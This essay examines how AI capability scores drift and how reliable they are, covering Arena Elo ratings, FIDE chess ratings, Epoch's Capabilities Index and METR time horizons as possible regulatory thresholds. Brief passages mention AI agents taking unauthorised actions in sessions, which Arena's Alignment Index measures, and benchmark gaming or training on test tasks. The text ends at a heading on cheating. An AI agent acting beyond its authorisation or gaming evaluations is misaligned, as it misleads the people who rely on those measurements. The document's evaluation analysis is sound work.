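Retiring a model distorts the ratings more when the questions change as well. Suppose visitors mostly ask for help with essays, and models P and Q win equally often. The organisers fix P at 1,000 and later retire it. Visitors then switch to programming questions, at which Q is weak, and a newcomer beats Q 76% of the time. The fit gives P and Q 1,000 points and the newcomer 1,200. But P may be just as good at programming as the newcomer. Its rating reflects how it did on essays, and it has no programming matches to correct that rating.

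Arena's questions and voters both change. Since May 2026, Arena has counted contests that it converts from ordinary chats. It noted that these contain longer and harder questions and more programming, and warned that adding earlier votes from them could shift scores slightly. The voters changed when Arena moved its video contests from the chat service Discord to its own site. On Discord, community members could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Now only the person who wrote the request can vote.

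It can be hard to tell whether such a change has moved a rating. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4 and found that the March version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152. They suspected that the visitors might have changed, since the June version had replaced the March one on the site. The March version had also never been compared with the models that arrived later. They brought the March version back to check, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which suggests that people really did prefer it.

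A company can also change a model without changing its name, as the same researchers warned. When a rating falls, as some do in mayerwin's tracker, the rating alone doesn't show whether the model got worse or the scale drifted.

The best evidence on whether voters' preferences drift comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions stayed fixed. Arena voters can pick the better answer or say that both are bad. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so the comparisons were stable. But voters became harder to please. They called both answers bad about as often at the end of the period as at the start, even though the models on the site had improved so much that the average one would have been expected to score 78% against the 2023 average,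 a lead of about 220 points.

Arena's Alignment Index for AI agents changed in a similar way in November 2026. Arena replaced its method of detecting failures with one in which several AI judges read each sampled session in full. According to Releasebot, the measured failure rates generally rose, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If a rule had restricted any model that took unauthorised actions in more than 2% of sessions, some models could have broken it when the method changed, without behaving any differently.

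In both cases the relative results were more stable than the absolute ones. A judge who becomes stricter with all models lowers all their scores, but the effect cancels out when we compare the models. An absolute threshold therefore requires consistent judging, which is easier when a computer can check the result, such as whether an attack reached a particular file, than when a person or an AI has to decide whether an answer was good enough.

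### Ranks and percentiles

Anchoring a scale cannot keep a model's rank fixed, because the rank changes whenever a stronger model is added or removed. If a law restricted only the five highest-ranked models, it would stop applying to those five once five better models were released, however dangerous the original five were.

A percentile, the share of other models that a model outranks, also changes when weaker models are added or removed. A model that ranks second of ten outranks eight of the other nine, or 89%. If ten weak models join, it outranks 18 of 19, or 95%. If the organisers instead retire the five weakest of the original ten, it outranks three of four, or 75%. A company could therefore raise its model's percentile by submitting weak models.

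Ranks, percentiles and ratings with a fixed average also hide progress that all models share. Suppose a new version 400 points stronger replaces each of A, B and C. If the organisers keep the average at 1,000, the new versions get 800, 1,000 and 1,200, the same ratings as the old ones. The new A is rated 800, although it is as strong as the old C, which was above the regulator's threshold of 1,100. If the organisers had kept the old A at 800 as an anchor, the new versions would have 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600, all above the threshold.

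### Inflation and deflation in chess

Chess federations have dealt with drift for decades. They still update ratings as results come in because players improve and decline. Newcomers with the wrong starting rating cause the same problem as D did.

In 2023, the statistician Jeff Sonas examined the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that players rated 200 points above their opponents should score 76% but had scored only 68% over the previous five years. Players rated 1,000 should score 8% against players rated 1,400 but scored 19%. Across the range from 1,000 to 2,000, players performed as if the real rating gaps were about 60% as large as the published ones.

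Some shortfall is normal, because ratings are uncertain. If a player with a rating of 1,700 is equally likely to have a true strength of 1,600 or 1,800, an opponent of strength 1,900 will score 74.5% on average instead of 76%. But that explains less than two of the eight missing percentage points.

Sonas blamed most of the problem on the formula for a player's first rating. Newcomers with low first ratings were usually better than those ratings implied. Between 2010 and 2013, players who started in the 1,100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games. At that time, other newcomers started too high and lost points, which roughly offset these gains. From 2015, far more newcomers started near the bottom. They took points from established players, who then became underrated and took points from their next opponents.

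This is called deflation, because the same rating comes to represent more skill. The number of players rated 2,200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, even though the full list grew enormously. Ratings near the bottom had fallen much further than ratings near the top, so the gaps between ratings were wrong too, and FIDE could not have corrected them by adding a constant to everyone's rating.

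FIDE corrected the ratings on 1 March 2024. Every player below 2,000 received a bonus of

0.4 × (2,000 − rating),

so a player on 1,000 moved to 1,400 and a player on 1,500 moved to 1,700. *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players* puts the number of players affected at about 350,000. If a club had been holding tournaments for players rated under 1,400, no rated player would have qualified the next day. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1,400 and began to include two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800 in each newcomer's first rating, which pulls low first ratings up.

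In a simulation by Sonas, the bonus removed about two thirds of the error in predicted scores. Most of the remaining error came from players rated above 2,000, whose ratings FIDE had left alone. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess compared the ratings of active players in June 2015 and June 2025 and concluded that flaws in the system, rather than weaker play, have steadily deflated ratings above 2,000.

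Ratings alone can't settle such questions, since they only compare players with their contemporaries. An older dispute was about inflation, in which the same rating comes to represent less skill. Around 1979, Anatoly Karpov was the only active player rated above 2,700, and by September 2012 there were 44. Either the best players had improved or the ratings had inflated. As an absolute measure, Regan and Haworth used a strong chess program to judge moves made in different years by players with similar ratings. They found little or no inflation between 1976 and 2009.

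## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

The chess program could compare players from 1976 and 2009 because it scored both by the same standard. A benchmark can do something similar for AI models because its questions or tasks stay the same when better models appear. But most benchmarks saturate within a few years, meaning the best models all score near the maximum, and new ones are often so hard that every model scores close to 0%. Both problems hide the differences between models.

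The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

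### From a table of scores to one scale

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a benchmark in place of the opponent and α added.

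Steepness measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a programming test. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

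The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as a third model links them. Suppose three models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Late | – | 73% | 4 |

We give both tests a steepness of 1 and set the easy test's difficulty at 0. Early scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Middle scored 88% on it, and σ(2) is 0.88, so Middle's capability is 2. Middle scored 27% on the hard test, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. Late scored 73% on the hard test, and σ(1) is 0.73, so Late's capability is 4. We can now predict that Late would score 98% on the easy test, which it never took.

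The comparison of Early and Late depends on Middle's scores. If Middle had scored 50% on the hard test by luck, the test's difficulty would have been estimated as 2 and Late's capability as 3.

It also depends on the steepness, which these four scores are too few to estimate. If the hard test had a steepness of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and Late's capability would be 3. Scores from a fourth model that took both tests could show which steepness is right. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, it would be 1 unit above Middle, and its predicted score on the hard test would be 50% with a steepness of 1 or 73% with a steepness of 2.

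Epoch AI does this for every model and benchmark at once. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which finds a range of plausible values for each quantity, and publishes the average and a 90% interval. The only data are benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so the formula doesn't assume that the index rises steadily over time.

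### Why the index needs two anchors

As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so benchmark scores can't determine the zero point. They can't determine the size of the unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness also gives the same predictions. Elo ratings do have a fixed unit, because their formula includes the constant 400.

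Ho and colleagues chose an old benchmark called WinoGrande and set its difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, had a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. With the paper's figures, the conversion is

index = 86.9 + 23.8 × capability,

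so WinoGrande, which had been at zero, would be at about 87.

The two anchors have no margin of error because their values are set by convention. If Epoch learns more about either of them, the other models' scores change instead. For example, if new results showed that GPT-5 is 10% further above Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch had thought, GPT-5 would stay at 150, but a model at 160 would drop to about 157, even though nobody had tested it again.

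### Scores that shift when Epoch refits

Epoch AI describes absolute index values as "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models with one another. It also warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the estimated capability of every other model that took it.

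The table shows the shifts by comparing an earlier Epoch AI list with the values Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier list | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 |

Some of the changes may come from new test results for these models. All the changes are well within the margins of error and too small to matter when comparing models. But a rule that restricted every model scoring above 148 would have covered o3-pro on the first list and not on the second.

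The margins of error matter more. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 161 and 162, with intervals about as wide. If a law had set a threshold at 162, Epoch could not have said with confidence whether any of the four had crossed it.

Newer models have since overtaken them. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have led the index since then.

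### Turning an index value back into test results

Although the scale is arbitrary, we can learn more about what a model can do from an ECI value than from an Elo rating. If we know each benchmark's difficulty and steepness, we can convert the value back into expected scores. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 166 should score about 99% and 84%. Ho and colleagues also converted the scale into the length of task that a model can complete.

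A regulator could therefore write a threshold of 150 as "expected to score at least 72% on ARC-AGI", which would still hold if the anchors changed. Because the puzzles stay the same, the threshold would also mean roughly the same thing in five years. The conversion still depends partly on the pool of models, since Epoch uses their scores to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and steepness.

These are averages, and a particular model can do much better or worse. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The index can't replace running a particular test when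 that result is needed, but it is useful for tests nobody has run and for comparing models too far apart in capability for any one test to measure both.

Expected benchmark scores may also be weak evidence of how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

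### Which benchmarks go in

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues admit that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also affect the index, because the fit would treat each half as a separate benchmark and roughly double the weight of the same questions.

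The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at cyberattacks with little change in its score. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. This is a serious problem for a danger threshold based on the index, because a model trained mainly to break into networks might score lower than an ordinary chatbot.

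There are also few benchmarks hard enough for the best models. Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score turn into large differences in estimated capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 index points, but going from 97% to 98% adds about 2. A few badly worded questions could easily cause a difference of that size. By contrast, almost every model does badly on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method has probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are.

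The index's formula has no maximum, as Epoch says, but the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores, after adjustment, are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would therefore get no value until somebody wrote harder tests. Until then, a safety rule that depended on the index could not be applied to the model that most needed checking.

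Companies can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch reduces the effect of selective publication by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It has some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than their scores suggest. An inflated score could trigger restrictions early, but an open model's inflated score could also help a company argue for releasing its own model on the grounds that the open one is already nearly as good.

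### One number for several abilities

The index works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two patterns explain most of the differences in scores. The first is general ability, and the second is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. The analyst named the second pattern "Claudiness" because it is common in Claude models.

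Epoch shows some of this variation with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness values from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from scores in that field alone. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

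These indices can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in other fields. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on every index, so the two are always 20 points apart, regardless of how much mathematical ability improved between them. The indices do show a sudden jump by one model.

### The Cyber ECI

The cybersecurity index is closest to a danger threshold. Because the general index covered so little cybersecurity, Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted the full set before estimating each model's cyber capability.

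Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced an early version of the index in June, with about fifteen benchmarks. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and had given it to selected partners so that they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests, but many of those tests were nearly saturated, and some of the results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. On the index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

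"Seven months ahead" helps a company decide how urgently to patch its software, but the figure depends on how fast other models had been improving. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, a gap that also depends on the pace of improvement. We can use that gap to estimate how long attackers may have to wait for a free equivalent, but not what they could do with it.

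The early index also left out some of the most important evidence. The UK AI Security Institute had tested models on Cooling Tower, a simulated network in which an AI agent must carry out a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Epoch couldn't include this result because the index required the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed, which the institute hadn't published. For someone deciding whether to release the model, those three successes are surely more informative than its position on the index.

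The benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could exploit a known weakness in software. An attacker also has to find the weakness, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code. In May 2026, after Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to finding vulnerabilities, so older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget.

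### Putting people on the scale

Fixed groups of people would give the index a reference point that doesn't depend on other models, but different tasks are hard for people and for models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles that many models have failed, and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that models answer easily, so no single capability value for people can predict both results.

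In August 2026, researchers tried to solve this by modeling each test-taker with four abilities instead of one. Alongside the models, they included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the weighted sum replaces *C* in the formula. The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and older question-answering tests.

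They found that the best models did better than every human group on scientific knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, for example, the best model scored 87.5% and experts 60.5%. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed average adults but not experts. On long tasks, they did about as well as skilled generalists.

These positions are much less certain than they look. Only 6% of the table had scores, and at first different runs of the fit produced different axes. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long tasks, which moved some forecasts by years. The result for scientific knowledge is more certain, but as the researchers say,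 it reflects how many facts models remember more than their ability to do science.

### Are ten points always the same amount?

Epoch describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing mainly that the equal intervals come from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch chose because it is conventional. On that curve, with a steepness of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as 1 unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as 2. Other curves fit the scores about as well and give different intervals.

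If three models released a year apart have index values of 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. But if we give the first model a value of 1 and double the value with every 10 index points, the models score 1, 2 and 4, and the improvement in the second year is twice that in the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and they predict the same benchmark scores if we redraw every benchmark's curve to fit the new values, so we can't use benchmark scores to determine which scale is right.

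Epoch's answer depends on assuming that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the index only ranks the models. The essay considers a stricter alternative, in which researchers build a set of equally steep benchmarks. A ten-point gain would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, much as a fixed Elo gain multiplies the odds of winning. That would be a real interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which needn't increase in proportion to the ability people care about.

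This objection matters for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it hardly matters for many other purposes. A rule that restricts every model scoring above 160, for example, depends only on the models' order. According to the essay, another choice of curve would mostly change the small gaps between neighbouring models and leave the overall pattern the same.

### Changes in slope

Epoch defends measuring the speed of progress by arguing that relative changes in slope are meaningful even though the slopes themselves aren't. In its September 2026 analysis, the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best earlier models. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the same rates would be about 0.59 and 0.25 units a year. Changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same number and shifting the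 zero point changes neither, so on both scales progress became a little more than twice as fast. Anthropic uses a ratio of this kind, calculated on its own version of the index, in its safety decisions.

The ratio does need equal intervals, though. In the example with three models, progress was steady on one scale and doubled on the other.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to strengthen the case for acceleration with four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's early data and checked how well they predicted later models. On three of them (the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the evaluator METR's measure of task length), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may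 be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no tools, which isn't what companies have been training them for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The essay also suggests that the index may appear to accelerate because new benchmarks tilted it towards the strengths of reasoning models. Many benchmarks appeared at about the same time as these models, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the models are good at. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is what such a tilt would produce. The task-length measure also joins easier tests to harder ones, so it could have the same fault. If so, its agreement with the ECI is weaker evidence than it seems.

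The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive, and real acceleration in coding and mathematics seems at least as likely. Epoch also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check automatically. A developer worried about AI that can write better AI might accept an index tilted towards coding, since coding is much of what it wants to measure, but it would be a problem if the tilt changed during the period being measured.

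Ho and colleagues also tested how reliably such a method detects acceleration. In simulations where models suddenly began to improve twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations without an acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. Epoch's later figures, which separate models by type instead of date, give a factor just above 2.

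## Time horizons: measuring models in human working time

An ECI value is hard to interpret until we convert it into expected benchmark scores. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

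### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes people 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests financial trades takes 8 hours.

The researchers timed professionals who had about five years of experience on average. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task is two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

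Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step fits a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI formula, *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The values of *h* and β are those that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

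Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%.

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

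We can also calculate the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. σ(*x*) is 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 4 hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The real models' 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average across those tasks, so its chance of completing any one of them may be far from even. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

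This matters for misuse because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, three tries at a 16-hour task would raise the chance of success from 23% to about 55%. But a model that fails once will often fail every time, so the real gain is smaller.

### New models don't move old horizons

The horizon formula looks much like the ones for Elo ratings and the ECI, with human time in place of an opponent's strength or a benchmark's difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty by timing people, not from the scores of other models, and then fits each model's curve separately. A much better new model would therefore not change any existing horizon.

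METR gives up some accuracy to get this. In March 2026 its researcher Alexander Barry compared ways of calculating horizons by checking how well each predicted results he had left out of the fit. METR reported that the best method used the same slope for all models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, also shares information between models and predicts better than Barry's best method.

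But when models share a slope, a new model's results can change that slope and slightly shift every other model's horizon. The more accurate methods therefore bring back a little of the drift that affects relative scores. A regulator could avoid this by estimating the shared slope once and keeping it fixed.

### Which tasks

The choice of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original results took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models.

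METR estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and recalculating the time horizon. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another reasonable set of software tasks could easily have given half or double the published figure.

A model's time horizon can vary greatly between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. A 4-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

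METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored many of them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible or other people are involved. The average task scored 3.2, while they estimated writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

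### Which people

Horizons also depend on who does the timed work. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's code to outside contractors and to the employees who maintained it. One fix took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, mostly because they didn't know the code.

If METR had timed people who were ten times faster on every task, every horizon would be ten times shorter. The models would be in the same order and their horizons would double just as often, but a model with an 8-hour horizon would have a 48-minute one instead, and a law restricting models with horizons above 4 hours would not apply to it. METR's standard tasks need little background knowledge, so insiders should have a smaller speed advantage over outsiders on them, but METR still advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take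 a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

The people who did the timed tasks often failed. Their horizon, calculated the same way as a model's, was only about 1.5 hours, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task they could finish. They estimate task length from successful attempts only, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since slow workers drop out.

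Estimated times are a bigger problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that missing timings are more common among the long tasks. The human times are therefore least reliable at the task lengths the best models have now reached.

Bad estimates can distort the apparent speed of progress too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, comes with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code. METR's contractors tried four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes, and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The original estimates made weak models look weaker than they were, so horizons seemed to double every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks.

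### Scoring and agent software

METR scores some tasks, such as making code run faster, automatically on a continuous scale, so it needs to set a pass mark. To pass, a model usually has to match human performance. Kwa and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon to nearly two hours, about the same as the stronger o3's with the usual pass mark. They think partial credit overstates ability, because averaging half marks is easier than matching people half the time.

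Automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability. METR later found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still not be good enough for any maintainer to accept.

A model also needs software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Kwa and colleagues used different software for two OpenAI models that struggled with the standard version. An engineer spent two to three weeks adapting the software for some models but almost no time for others. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. METR has since tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no significant difference from its own software.

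More computing power might raise horizons further. Over 80% of successful runs in the original study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so a determined attacker could afford many more attempts or much longer ones. However, most of the models stopped improving well before they reached the limit on generated text.

### What the statistics can change

METR corrected an error in its calculations on 3 March 2026. A term in the fit had made the curves too shallow, and removing it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then checked how much other reasonable choices in the analysis would matter, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

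| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Only private tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a hypothetical model that never fails a short task has a shorter horizon than the real model, even though it is better. This happens because the formula assumes a strong model will succeed almost every time on very easy tasks. When the real model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry tried about ten other curves, some of which are less affected by such failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon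 by up to 100%.

The adjustment for human times is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, the longest times in a list of tasks are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks. He couldn't rule out that the right correction was zero or as much as 60%.

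The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a handful of machine learning research problems that METR has published. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, where Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Either way, five tasks out of 228 account for nearly five hours of the model's time horizon.

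All the results in the table are within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. This suggests that METR was honest about its errors, but the spread of results is a problem for anyone who wants to use the number. If a company had promised extra safeguards at 8 hours, Opus 4.6 would have needed them under the first two calculations but not under the other three. Anyone setting a threshold based on a time horizon would have to specify the tasks, the curve and the treatment of uncertainty before anyone saw the result.

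### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes people more than 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Its 50% horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on the slope. With a slope of 1 per doubling of task length, the horizon is 42 hours; with 0.6 it is 79 hours, and with 0.4 it is 177 hours. The results on short tasks give some information about the slope, but as we have just seen, they can be misleading.

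In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks could still show that a model had passed an 8-hour threshold, but not that it was below a 40-hour threshold.

The shape of the curve matters even more for tasks far beyond the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's human time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a 4-hour horizon would have a 6% chance of completing a 16-hour task, compared with 23% under METR's formula. For a 64-hour task, the chance would be about 1 in 65,000, compared with 8%.

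For somebody worried about a 64-hour cyberattack, one of these figures is negligible and the other is alarming. Barry found that a more flexible version of the half-life curve predicted models' results about as well as METR's curve, so the existing data don't show which curve is more accurate for very long tasks.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

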